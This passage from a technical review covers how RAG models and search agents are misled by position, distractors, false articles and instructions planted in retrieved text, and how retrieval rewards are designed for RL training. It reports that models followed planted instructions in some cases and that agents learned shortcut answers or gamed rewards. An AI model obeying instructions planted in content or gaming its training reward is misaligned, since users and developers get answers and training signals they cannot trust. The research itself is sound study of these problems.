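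Some of these changes must be due to chance, because the models' answers can vary slightly from run to run. Adding a timestamp changed the outcome in only about 5% of pairs, so chance probably explains no more than that, and the 15% for simpler wording is mostly a real effect. The metadata results are more doubtful. Yang, Wu and colleagues built a harder test from pairs on which both models had changed between right and wrong. Llama-3.1-8B should have scored near zero on this test. Its robustness rate was between 10% and 24% for four of the five kinds of feature, but 94% for metadata.

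The hard test exaggerates how often the problem occurs because it contains only failures. On a separate test, with TriviaQA questions and web pages retrieved through Bing, both models had robustness rates between 87.5% and 99%. Larger models were also somewhat sensitive. GPT-4o's robustness rate was 89% on the hard pairs that added a Twitter address. Within the Qwen2.5 family, robustness generally improved up to 32 billion parameters, then fell at 72 billion for three of the five kinds of feature.

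As a remedy, Yang, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on more than 30,000 examples built from pairs where a change in the passage had changed the outcome. One version used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to give the right answer with both passages. The other used direct preference optimisation to teach it to prefer the right answer to a wrong one with both. On the hard test, robustness to style changes rose from 10% to 96.5% with either method. On the web pages, it rose from 87.5% to 88.5% with fine-tuning and to 94.5% with preference optimisation.

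The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so a model that is wrong with both passages counts as robust. When Mistral-7B had neither the answer in memory nor a passage containing it, its robustness rate was about 99% because it was nearly always wrong.

### Position in the results

A passage's position clearly affects models when little else differs between passages. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) placed one relevant passage among four weak distractors and varied its position. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 82.7% with the relevant passage last and 79.0% with it second. But when they used the top five passages from a real search engine, no ordering did significantly better than a random shuffle. They attribute this to strong distractors also tending to rank near the top, so an ordering that puts relevant passages in favoured positions puts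 distractors there too.

Search agents may be more susceptible to accidental features than models that are simply given documents, because they also choose which results to open. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten recent models in small fictional worlds, where knowledge from training was little help. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document ahead of the right one made nine of the models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models instead received all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one of them.

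Part of the effect came from which documents the agents chose to open. With the wrong document first, Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials where it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 where it didn't. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the trials where it opened the right document. The agents had only three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents, so they couldn't investigate a contradiction. The effect might be smaller with more calls.

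The search engine can also cause apparent position effects, which a developer who saw only the final answers could easily attribute to the answering model. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) kept the answering model fixed and changed only the retriever, the model that finds passages. Answer accuracy varied with the position of the evidence, following a pattern that matched each retriever's training data. With a single retrieved passage, an index of position sensitivity was 0.448 for the worst of the retrievers trained on skewed data and 0.104 for one trained on evidence from all positions.

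### Overlap with the question and stray answers

Cuconasu and colleagues also measured how distracting a passage is. They gave a model an irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$\text{distracting effect}=1-P(\text{model declines}\mid\text{question, passage}).$$

A passage counted as a hard distractor if its distraction score was above 0.8. More than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results from the embedding-based search engines, which match passages by meaning. Engines that were better at finding relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. In the controlled test, adding one hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average.

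In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared unrelated documents with distractors that a language model had written for each question. On MuSiQue, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3 with no distractor, 85.0 with an unrelated document and 37.4 with a distractor written for the question. Across their tests, as distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. But resemblance doesn't explain all the harm, since DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0 to 69.0 with an unrelated document and to 67.2 with one written for the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues measured similarity of meaning rather than shared words, so their results don't show that word overlap alone misleads a model.

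There is less evidence on whether models rely on stray answer strings. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) describes earlier work that could separate their effect from that of overlap with the question, because it generated some passages that contain the question without the answer and others that contain the answer without the question. Common labelling methods hide the problem. Yang, Wu and colleagues, for example, counted a passage as good if it contained the answer's wording, so a passage that mentioned 49 for some other reason would have qualified for the indium question.

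Similar problems arise when agents retrieve records of their own past attempts. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes an agent that goes to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, even though the right action depends on the household task. With one memory system, a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on household tasks rose from 51.9% to 76.3%, but the model also reasoned from misleading associations more often. When the associated things shared a cause that was not recorded, the rate rose from 7.3% to 61.8%. Some increase was inevitable, since a model without memory has no misleading records to follow.

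### False statements and planted instructions

A single false article can outweigh a large amount of true evidence. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional collections of websites, with 15,476 articles in total, and placed one detailed but false article at the top of the agent's first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could use up to 100 rounds of tool calls and several independent articles supported the truth. The agents rarely searched further when sources disagreed. The comparison condition had no false article at all, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from the false claim and how much from its prominent position.

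Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, tried to train a model to use the good parts of a contaminated result and reject the rest. They mixed the supporting evidence for multi-hop questions with material such as a wrong summary, a similarly named but wrong entity, outdated information or an instruction aimed at the model. In a pilot with two small Qwen3.5 models, unusual formatting and outdated text caused no failures in 100 cases each. When there was unsafe content, the models used the evidence selectively in only 20% to 30% of cases, and otherwise accepted or rejected everything.

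Their training reward was +1 for a complete, correct answer that adopted none of the planted material, −1 for adopting any of it or failing to search, and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for long outputs. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using fixed rules to compute the reward in one run and a judge model in the other. The results below are for 325 test questions, 275 of which contained a planted instruction.

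| Model | Correct answer | Adopted planted material | Correct without adopting any | Followed a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.9% | 72.6% | 22.5% | 5.1% |
| Trained with fixed rules | 84.9% | 69.2% | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Trained with a judge model | 86.8% | 68.9% | 26.5% | 5.8% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and planted instructions were no less effective after training. Before training, 203 of the model's 276 correct answers included planted material, and an outcome reward would have given them full credit. The count of 203 may be too high, because the scoring program also searched the model's reasoning for forbidden phrases. It made allowances for nearby words such as "false", but could still penalise a model for mentioning a false claim while considering it.

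### Sensitivity before and after training

Most of these experiments tested models that had not been trained to search with reinforcement learning, so the models' sensitivities could have come from pretraining or ordinary instruction training. Lee and colleagues provide one of the few before-and-after comparisons. They trained three models with an outcome reward on data that included distractors. The table shows the models' scores on three retrieval question sets, with a written distractor present each time.

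| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.1 → 31.8 | 29.0 → 28.0 | 17.5 → 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.1 → 26.9 | 26.0 → 47.0 | 8.1 → 34.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.5 → 40.5 | 61.0 → 63.3 | 46.5 → 50.3 |

The DeepSeek model improved considerably, the largest model improved a little, and the smallest improved on only one set. With unrelated documents instead, the smallest model got worse on all three sets. So outcome-only training doesn't always make distraction worse, at least when the training data include distractors. But these scores reflect both resistance to distractors and general ability to answer the questions.

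Comparing each model's scores with and without distractors separates resistance to distractors from general improvement at answering questions. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on gold passages alone and on gold passages mixed with distractors. In their most successful setup on MuSiQue, half the training questions had few distractors and half had many. Token F1 on MuSiQue rose from 25.9 to 47.2 with distractors and from 41.2 to 65.1 without them, so the gap grew from 15.3 to 17.9 points. The gap stayed at about 7.3 points on HotpotQA and shrank from 21.6 to 4.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Training also rewarded the model for citing the right passages, so it wasn't outcome-only.

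No published study seems to test a search agent's reliance on format and style before and after outcome-only training. The nearest evidence comes from Yang, Wu and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model derived from V3. On their hard test, R1 was less robust to all five kinds of change. Its robustness rate for style was 84.5%, against 96.5% for V3. But R1 also writes much longer reasoning, and that alone might explain the difference. When they prompted Qwen2.5-72B to write notes on a passage before answering, with no further training, its robustness fell for four of the five kinds. Running their paired passages through an agent such as Search-R1 before and after training could settle the question.

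## Rewards for retrieving annotated evidence

An outcome reward often penalizes good searches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, sampled attempts from a 3-billion-parameter model at four points in Search-R1 training. They looked at the searches leading up to the first passage that contained the reference answer. Between 38% and 51% of the tokens in those searches belonged to attempts that ended with a wrong answer. Training therefore discouraged those tokens unless every attempt at the question failed.

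A developer who knows what evidence a question calls for can reward the search directly. The developer must then decide what counts as finding evidence and which part of the attempt gets the credit.

### Three ways to score a search

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares three signals. Each scores an attempt after its t-th search, giving a value φ(t) between 0 and 1 based on D, the set of all passages retrieved so far.

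Answer match is the cheapest, because it needs only the reference answer:

$$\phi_{\text{match}}(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any passage in } D \text{ contains the reference answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Evidence coverage needs annotations. The developers split each question into subquestions and mark the passages that answer each one. Let V be the set of subquestions, and let c(v) be 1 if the agent has retrieved every passage marked for subquestion v, and 0 if it hasn't. Then

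$$\phi_{\text{cov}}(t)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}c(v).$$

Dependency coverage is stricter. It counts a subquestion only if the agent has covered it and all the subquestions it depends on already count. If S is the set of subquestions that count after search t,

$$\phi_{\text{dep}}(t)=\frac{|S|}{|V|}.$$

One of Huang and colleagues' questions is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. Answering it takes three steps, each depending on the one before: identifying the monarch (A, Naratheinkha), his father (B, Narathu), and the father's dynasty (C, Pagan). In one attempt, the first search returned passages about both kings but not the passage marked for the family link, B. The agent had covered A and C, so its coverage was 2/3, but its dependency coverage was 1/3 because C doesn't count without B. If a later search had found B, both B and C would have counted,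 raising dependency coverage to 1.

Dependency coverage gives no credit for a fact until the agent can connect it to the question. It rarely differs from coverage. Coverage was higher than dependency coverage at some point in only 310 of 7,680 training attempts, and the agent earned the withheld credit through a later search in only 21.

Answer match makes more mistakes, and nearly all of them are matches with passages that don't support the answer. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on the annotated passages for 90,447 HotpotQA training questions. It missed the answer for only 34 of the 84,966 questions that weren't yes-or-no. They didn't measure how often it matched passages that contain the answer's wording but don't support it. Short answers make that error likely, and about 16% of the questions in the combined Natural Questions and HotpotQA training data have a reference answer of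 four characters or fewer. The test also found a match for about 2,200 of the 5,481 yes-or-no questions, presumably because it accepts the letters anywhere, including the "no" in "known".

Even so, answer match gives a rough idea of how many right answers depend on retrieved text. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that Search-R1 training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's right answers on Bamboogle from 25 to 35 out of 125. But the number of right answers for which the retrieved text contained the reference answer fell from 21 to 15, and their share of all right answers fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The agent was probably answering more from parametric memory. There was a similar but smaller fall on MuSiQue. Averaged over all seven question sets, though, the share rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, so outcome-only training doesn't always make agents rely less on evidence.

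### Why developers pay only for new evidence

Suppose a question has three subquestions, and the developer gives the agent a reward equal to its current coverage after every search. An agent that finds one fact and then repeats the same query three times gets a total reward of 4 × 1/3, or 4/3. An agent that finds one fact with its first search and the other two with its second gets 1/3 + 1, which is also 4/3, so repeating a query would be rewarded as much as finding the remaining facts.

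Huang and colleagues therefore pay only for the gain over the best score so far:

$$e_t=\max\Big(0,\ \phi(t)-\max_{u<t}\phi(u)\Big),\qquad \phi(0)=0.$$

The gains across an attempt add up to its final score. The agent that repeats itself now earns 1/3 in total, and the one that finds everything earns 1. *EG-GRPO* (2026) applies the same principle to lists of facts, crediting each fact only at the turn where it first appears.

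This rule neither rewards nor penalises a repeated search. StepSearch, an earlier method, does penalise redundant queries, according to *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026).

Coverage can also reward a search that the agent doesn't need, because it gives credit only for retrieving particular paragraphs, even when the same fact appears elsewhere. In another example from Huang and colleagues, the question is where an American historian of film and visual media has been a professor since 1966. An agent trained with coverage rewards identified Robert A. Rosenstone with its first search, and the passage it retrieved also named his university, Caltech. Its coverage was only 1/2, because the annotators had listed a different passage, about his career, for the second subquestion. A second search retrieved that passage and raised coverage to 1, though the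 agent already had the answer.

### An answer-match bonus that didn't help

In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues added an answer-match bonus of 0.1 to the reward for the whole attempt. They also rewarded keeping to the required format, with 0.2 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

| Final answer | Reference answer in retrieved text | Reward, 3B model | Reward, 7B model |
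|---|---|---|---|
| Right | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Right | no | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | no | 0.2 | 0.4 |

They compared agents trained with and without the bonus, using both PPO and GRPO. The scores are exact match averaged over the seven question sets.

| Model and algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
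| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus lowered the score in three of the four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. Jin and colleagues conclude that retrieval rewards are unnecessary, because an agent that searches well will answer more questions correctly and earn the outcome reward anyway. They add that rewarding answer match may push the agent away from search strategies it would otherwise have learned.

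Their experiment doesn't test whether a retrieval reward can discourage shortcuts. The agent received the bonus only when its final answer was wrong, so a right answer based on a passage earned the same reward as a lucky guess.

The retrieval bonus also weakened the incentive to use evidence well. Answering correctly added 0.5 to the 7-billion-parameter model's reward if it had retrieved the answer, and 0.6 if it hadn't. Jin and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 0.5, and found that larger ones did more harm. With a bonus of 0.5, the model would earn 0.9 for a wrong answer after a successful search, leaving only 0.1 to gain by reading the passage correctly.

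### Credit for the query that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues paid for evidence whether or not the final answer was right, and they compared two ways of assigning the credit.

They first built questions for which they could measure coverage. They took pairs of people, places or things that appear in the same Wikipedia sentence and are linked by a relation in Wikidata. They joined these relations into chains, and into subquestions with two conditions, such as which university two people both attended. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, described each starting point so that the question wouldn't name it, and templates supplied the rest of the wording. The 14,000 training questions include 2,500 with one step, 3,300 with two, 4,900 with three and 3,300 with four. The corpus contains all the passages marked as evidence, whereas evidence was often missing for questions in the training set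 that Zhao and colleagues examined.

They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with five attempts per question and token F1 as the outcome reward. In the first version, they added the retrieval gains to the total reward with a weight of 0.25:

$$R_i=r_i+0.25\sum_t e_{it},$$

where r is the outcome reward of attempt i. GRPO then treats this total like any other reward. If an attempt retrieves good evidence and misreads it, the bonus therefore raises the advantage of the misreading as well as that of the search.

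The second version, called local credit, leaves the outcome advantage alone. It compares each search's gain with the gains at the same step in the other attempts at that question, and adds the result only to the tokens of the query:

$$A_{\text{query}}=A_i^{\text{out}}+0.5\cdot\frac{L}{|Q|}\cdot\frac{e_{it}-\operatorname{mean}(e_t)}{\operatorname{std}(e_t)}.$$

Here, |Q| is the number of tokens in the query and L is the number of tokens in the whole tool call that contains it. A query that finds less than the others at the same step loses credit, even if the attempt ends with a correct answer.

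Huang and colleagues tested each agent on 3,197 questions from the seven usual datasets. The table gives average F1 and the scores for multi-hop and single-fact questions.

| Training reward | All questions | Multi-hop | Single-fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 51.25 | 46.26 | 56.65 |
| Coverage added to the total | 52.64 | 48.40 | 57.22 |
| Dependency coverage added to the total | 52.82 | 48.05 | 57.99 |
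| Answer match added to the total | 52.66 | 48.38 | 57.28 |
| Coverage, local credit | 54.34 | 51.07 | 57.88 |
| Dependency coverage, local credit | 52.96 | 49.37 | 56.84 |
| Answer match, local credit | 53.51 | 49.33 | 58.03 |

All six retrieval rewards beat the outcome reward alone. The three signals did almost equally well when added to the total. With local credit, coverage did best, mainly because of a gain of nearly five points on multi-hop questions. Answer match did about as well as coverage on single-fact questions, where there is usually no intermediate evidence to track.

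Huang and colleagues tested whether local credit worked because it went to the right searches. For each question and search step, they randomly reassigned the nonzero credits among the five attempts. The amounts stayed the same, but a query could now receive credit for what a different query had found. Shuffling lowered average F1 from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage credit and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer-match credit.

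The shuffled runs also suggest how much these scores can vary by chance. Shuffled credit contains almost no information about which search was better, yet the agent scored 0.97 points above outcome-only training in one case and 0.86 below it in the other. Huang and colleagues give a single score for each method, with no repeated runs, so a difference of about a point may be chance. The differences among the three signals when added to the total are within that range. Chance could also account for much of the gain of about 1.4 points from adding any of them. The gain of 3.09 points from local coverage credit is harder to attribute to chance, and that agent also beat outcome-only training on each of the seven sets.

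Most of the benefit of local credit seems to come from correcting the credit in groups where the outcome reward already provides a signal, rather than from supplying a signal where there is none. When Huang and colleagues restricted local coverage credit to groups with unequal answer scores, F1 was 54.02, close to the full result. When they restricted it to groups whose five answer scores were equal, from which outcome-only GRPO learns nothing, F1 was only 52.07. Local credit may also have little signal to add in these ties. In a sample of 768 groups from short training runs, 332 were tied, and dependency coverage differed between attempts in only 63 of those.

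The comparison between local credit and a bonus on the total isn't quite fair, because the two also differ in how strongly they update the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match this strength.

Earlier work also found that it matters which turn gets the credit. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA in a simplified setting where the agent searched at most once before answering. The agent earned 0.5 if the search results contained an accepted answer, whether or not its own answer was right, plus smaller rewards for format and correct tool use. Exact match was 0.335 when they merged all the rewards into one total and 0.501 when they credited the search rewards to the search turn alone.

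The two agents found the answer about equally often, in roughly 74% and 79% of searches, so most of the improvement came from better answers. This makes sense if the merged reward was reinforcing bad answers that followed good searches. However, the size of the improvement may not carry over to other settings, because outcome-only GRPO scored zero in the same setup, a sign that training was unstable.

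*STAMP* (2026) credits the action that first exposed the verified evidence. It notes that many newer methods still spread an evidence reward evenly over all of an attempt's actions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jin and colleagues found no benefit from a retrieval reward, while Huang and colleagues found that every version they tried helped. Even answer match helped in Huang and colleagues' experiments, so the choice of signal can't fully explain the difference. Their agents also improved somewhat when the bonus was added to the total reward, so local credit can't fully explain it either.

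The rule for giving the bonus is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues gave it to their agents whether the answer was right or wrong, so a right answer scored higher with evidence than without. In Jin and colleagues' setup, evidence did not raise the score of a right answer.

The training questions also differed. Jin and colleagues used Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where many questions need only one fact, and searched the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which lacks some of the annotated evidence. More than four fifths of Huang and colleagues' questions have at least two steps, and all their evidence is available. An agent can learn more from a retrieval reward when it must find several passages and is able to find them.

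Unstable training may account for some of Jin and colleagues' results. When a run collapsed, they stopped it and tested the last version of the model from before the collapse. They don't say which runs this affected, but an early collapse could explain why the smaller model lost nearly five points with PPO and none with GRPO. The studies also used different models, outcome scores and bonus sizes, and nobody has varied these one at a time. A simple test would be to repeat Jin and colleagues' experiment and give the bonus for right answers too.

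### More evidence, but no clear improvement in using it

Huang and colleagues then ran their best agent and the outcome-only agent on 1,200 of their own questions, held out of training, and measured how much of the marked evidence each retrieved.

| Measure | Outcome only | Local coverage credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 27.51% | 31.97% |
| Questions with no evidence found | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with all evidence found | 142 | 167 |
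| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

The agent trained with coverage credit found more evidence while searching only slightly more. It still found no evidence for 46% of the questions. About two fifths of the questions share some evidence with the training set, so the gain on entirely new material could be smaller.

Both agents answered better when they found more evidence. The agent trained with coverage credit learned to find more passages, but it didn't clearly learn to use them better, since it didn't consistently score higher than the other agent at the same level of coverage.

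Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different method, which adjusts the outcome advantage by up to 10% according to whether the search found the answer and whether the agent then answered correctly. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of questions where the retrieved text contained the answer from 45.8% to 64.7%. The agent's accuracy on those questions barely changed, from 65.98% to 66.17%.

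Neither result rules out better use of evidence. An agent that searches better will find passages for questions where the other agent found none, and those questions may be harder. If so, unchanged accuracy at a given level of coverage could hide some improvement. Giving both agents the same passages and comparing their answers would show whether one uses evidence better.

With local credit, though, the way the agent reads will probably change little, because the extra credit goes only to the tokens of the query. The tokens in which the agent interprets a passage and writes its answer still receive the outcome advantage.

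### The five attempts with a coverage bonus

The fragrance question shows how much a coverage bonus can discourage a shortcut. Suppose annotators marked three facts: the singer is Britney Spears, she was born in McComb, and McComb is in Mississippi. The first attempt finds all three. The attempt that leaves out the state finds a passage that names only the town, so it covers two. The shortcut attempt copies "McComb, Mississippi" from a passage about railways and covers none. With a weight of 0.25, the rewards and advantages are as follows.

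| Invented trajectory | Answer reward | Coverage | Total reward | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the singer, then reads her birthplace | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | +1.10 | +1.29 |
| Copies the first place name in the top passage | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.10 | +0.87 |
| Finds the singer and the town, leaves out the state | 0 | 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.73 | −0.53 |
| No search, recalls the wrong singer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
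| Four fruitless searches | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 | −0.81 |

The careful attempt now gets a higher advantage than the shortcut, but training still reinforces the shortcut. With a bonus of weight w, the group's mean reward is 0.4 + w/3, while the shortcut always earns 1. Its advantage turns negative only if

$$1<0.4+\frac{w}{3},\quad\text{that is, } w>1.8.$$

A smaller weight can still help. With a weight above 0.6, the two attempts that relied on evidence get a higher advantage on average than the shortcut. But once the weight passes 1, an agent can get a higher reward by collecting all the evidence and answering wrongly than by answering correctly without it. Huang and colleagues chose 0.25 partly so that a completely right answer always outranks a completely wrong one. Among pairs of saved training attempts with different answer scores, that weight reversed the outcome reward's ranking in only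 0.57% of pairs with dependency coverage and 1.49% with answer match.

The weight matters much less when the answer scores are tied, as they are on a question that the agent always gets wrong. If all five attempts had answered wrongly with the same coverage as before, the rewards would be w, 0, 2w/3, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the advantages would be +1.41, −0.71, +0.71, −0.71 and −0.71 for practically any positive weight, even a tiny one.

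An answer-match bonus would not discourage this shortcut. The railway passage contains the reference answer, so the first two attempts would both earn 1 + w and the others would earn 0. Standardising these rewards gives the same advantages as without the bonus, whatever the value of w.

Local coverage credit treats the queries and the answer separately. The next table assumes that each query fills its whole tool call, so L/|Q| is 1. It also assumes that the first attempt finds the singer with one search and both remaining facts with the next.

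| Invented trajectory | First query | Second query | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the singer, then reads her birthplace | +1.53 | +1.60 | +1.10 |
| Copies the first place name in the top passage | +0.66 | none | +1.10 |
| Finds the singer and the town, leaves out the state | −0.30 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| No search, recalls the wrong singer | none | none | −0.73 |
| Four fruitless searches | −1.16 | −1.23 | none |

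Training now favours the query that found the singer over the one that returned the railway passage. It also penalises the third attempt's first query much less for the incomplete answer. That attempt's second query is not penalised any less, because the one fact it added was only average for that step. The shortcut occurs in the final answer, and those tokens still receive +1.10.

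## Rewards for relevance scored by a model

A coverage reward requires annotated evidence for every training question, and few question sets outside research include it. Developers can instead use a model to estimate how useful a search was. Most of these estimates still require the reference answer, but the outcome reward already requires it.

| Reward | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
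| Relevance | The question and the passages from one search | A judge model rates how relevant the passages are | 0 to 1 per search |
| Sufficiency | The question, the reference answer, and all reasoning and passages so far | A judge model decides whether the text supports the answer | 0 or 1 per attempt |
| Probability gain | The question, the reference answer, and the attempt before and after a search | The agent's own model computes how likely the answer is each time | Change in probability, per search |
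| Answer-score gain | The same | A model answers the question each time, and a program scores both answers | Change in score, per search |
| New material | Gold passages and the passages retrieved so far | A program measures how much closer the search came to the gold passages and subtracts a penalty for repeats | −1 to 1 per search |

The last reward needs gold passages but no model, so it is a softer form of coverage. It is included here because its developers also call it information gain, the usual name for the two gains above.

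### Relevance to the question

In *R3-RAG*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter judge model to score how relevant the documents retrieved by each search were to the original question, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They first trained the search agent to imitate 51,254 successful attempts generated by a larger model, then trained it with PPO on 8,192 HotpotQA questions. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at each stage.

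| Training | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.7% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 59.0% | 31.4% | 45.2% |
| Imitation, then outcome and relevance rewards | 61.0% | 32.2% | 46.6% |

The outcome reward added 3.6 points and the relevance reward another 1.4. Li and colleagues trained their models twice but don't report how much the two runs differed, so some or all of the 1.4 points could be due to chance.

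The way R3-RAG ties relevance to the answer may also have limited the gain. It multiplies each search's relevance score by a factor that depends on the final answer. The listed settings are 0.6 for a right answer, −0.2 for a wrong one and −0.1 for none. If an attempt ends with a right answer, a search rated 0.9 receives 0.54 and a search rated 0.1 receives 0.06. If it ends with a wrong answer, they receive −0.18 and −0.02, so training penalises the better search nine times as heavily. An outcome reward already discourages good searches in failed attempts, and this rule makes the problem worse.

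The judge also compares the documents with the original question, not with the agent's query. This keeps the agent from being rewarded for easy queries on unrelated subjects, but it can undervalue the later steps of a multi-step search. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is which of two films, *The Model Couple* or *Thendral Veesum*, had the director who was born earlier. The agent has to find the directors, William Klein and B. S. Ranga, and then their birth dates. A passage with Klein's birth date is essential, but if it mentions neither film, a judge that isn't given the earlier passages can't connect it to the question.

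*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) estimates which searches were good without a relevance judge. It pools the documents from all attempts that reached the right answer and calls them "silver". A search in a failed attempt counts as probably correct if it returned only silver documents. This method can mark Klein's birth date as useful, because successful attempts will have retrieved it. But an attempt that reached the right answer by guessing also adds its irrelevant documents to the pool.

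### Relevance and declining to answer

A relevance score can also apply to what the model writes. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model that doesn't search. It receives a question with a set of documents, writes out its reasoning, and gives either an answer or a code that means the documents don't contain one. A ranking model, the kind that search engines use to sort results, scores how relevant a text is to the question. If q is the question, r the model's reasoning and D the set of documents, the reward is

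$$R_{\text{rel}}=\text{Rel}(q,r)-\max_{d\in D}\text{Rel}(q,d).$$

The reward is positive only if the reasoning is more relevant to the question than any single document. Rajapakse and de Rijke intend this to encourage the model to combine documents and ignore distractors. They also reward correct answers. For training questions whose evidence they replaced with distractors, the correct answer is to decline.

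The table averages their results over three question sets, two biomedical and one drawn from Wikipedia.

| Training | Correctly declines without evidence | Accuracy with evidence only | Accuracy with distractors added | Wrongly declines with distractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 46.0% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| All rewards except relevance | 93.0% | 53.6% | 49.0% | 31.9% |
| All rewards | 87.3% | 60.9% | 59.9% | 19.8% |

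The model learned to decline from the reward for correct answers, and learned it too well. The relevance reward corrected much of the excess and made distractors almost harmless. (The averages leave out a fourth set, StrategyQA, because its figures don't add up. With distractors, the model trained without the relevance reward supposedly declined wrongly on 92% of questions and answered 30% correctly.)

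The formula probably doesn't work the way its designers describe. For a given question and set of documents, the highest document score is the same whatever the model writes, so subtracting it can't make one response score better than another. Scores differ only by how relevant the reasoning is to the question, and the ranking model never checks the reasoning against the documents. An invented explanation that stays on topic could score as well as a grounded one. The reward may have reduced needless refusals simply because "the documents don't mention this" is less relevant to a question than an attempt to answer it.

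### Whether the evidence is enough

An agent can retrieve only relevant passages and still miss a needed fact. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, therefore score everything the agent has collected. Their system, TIRESRAG-R1, uses an 8-billion-parameter model as a judge, which receives the question, the reference answer, and the agent's reasoning and passages. They prompt the judge to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, answer each from the supplied text alone, and output 1 if the text is sufficient or 0 if it isn't.

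In the instructions' example, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives the board's dates as 1963 to 2001, so the score is 1.

He and colleagues give the judge the reference answer because, without it, the judge more often accepted insufficient evidence. The judge also reads the agent's reasoning together with the passages, so if the agent writes down a fact from parametric memory, the judge could still mistake it for evidence.

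The total reward at training step t, out of T steps, is

$$R=F_1+a_t\,(0.6\,R_{\text{think}}+0.3\,R_{\text{suff}}+0.3\,R_{\text{reflect}}),\qquad a_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{(t-0.9T)/10}}.$$

The other two scores rate the agent's reasoning and whether it corrected a wrong first answer. The weight a stays close to 1 for most of training, then drops near the end to focus training on the answer. Questions are also weighted by sufficiency, so one for which no attempt finds enough evidence counts about three times as much as one for which every attempt does.

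Across four multi-hop question sets, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the full method averaged 39.3% exact match. Removing only the sufficiency reward lowered the average to 31.4%, below the 33.8% for plain GRPO. The eight-point drop may therefore partly reflect harm from the other two rewards when they are used without the sufficiency reward. He and colleagues suggest that, without it, the model may have gamed the remaining rewards and neglected its documents. They didn't test adding only the sufficiency reward to the answer reward. Plain GRPO was also a weak baseline, because its reward collapsed partway through training.

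### How much a search changes the answer

Information gain is a more direct measure of a search's value, because it compares how well the model can answer before and after. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO), use the probability that the agent's own model assigns to the reference answer. After each search, the software adds a line stating that there is now enough information, followed by the reference answer, and reads off the probability of each token. If the answer a has L tokens, and h is the question and the attempt up to search t, then

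$$P_t=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(a_j\mid h_t,a_{<j})\right),\qquad r_t=P_t-P_{t-1}.$$

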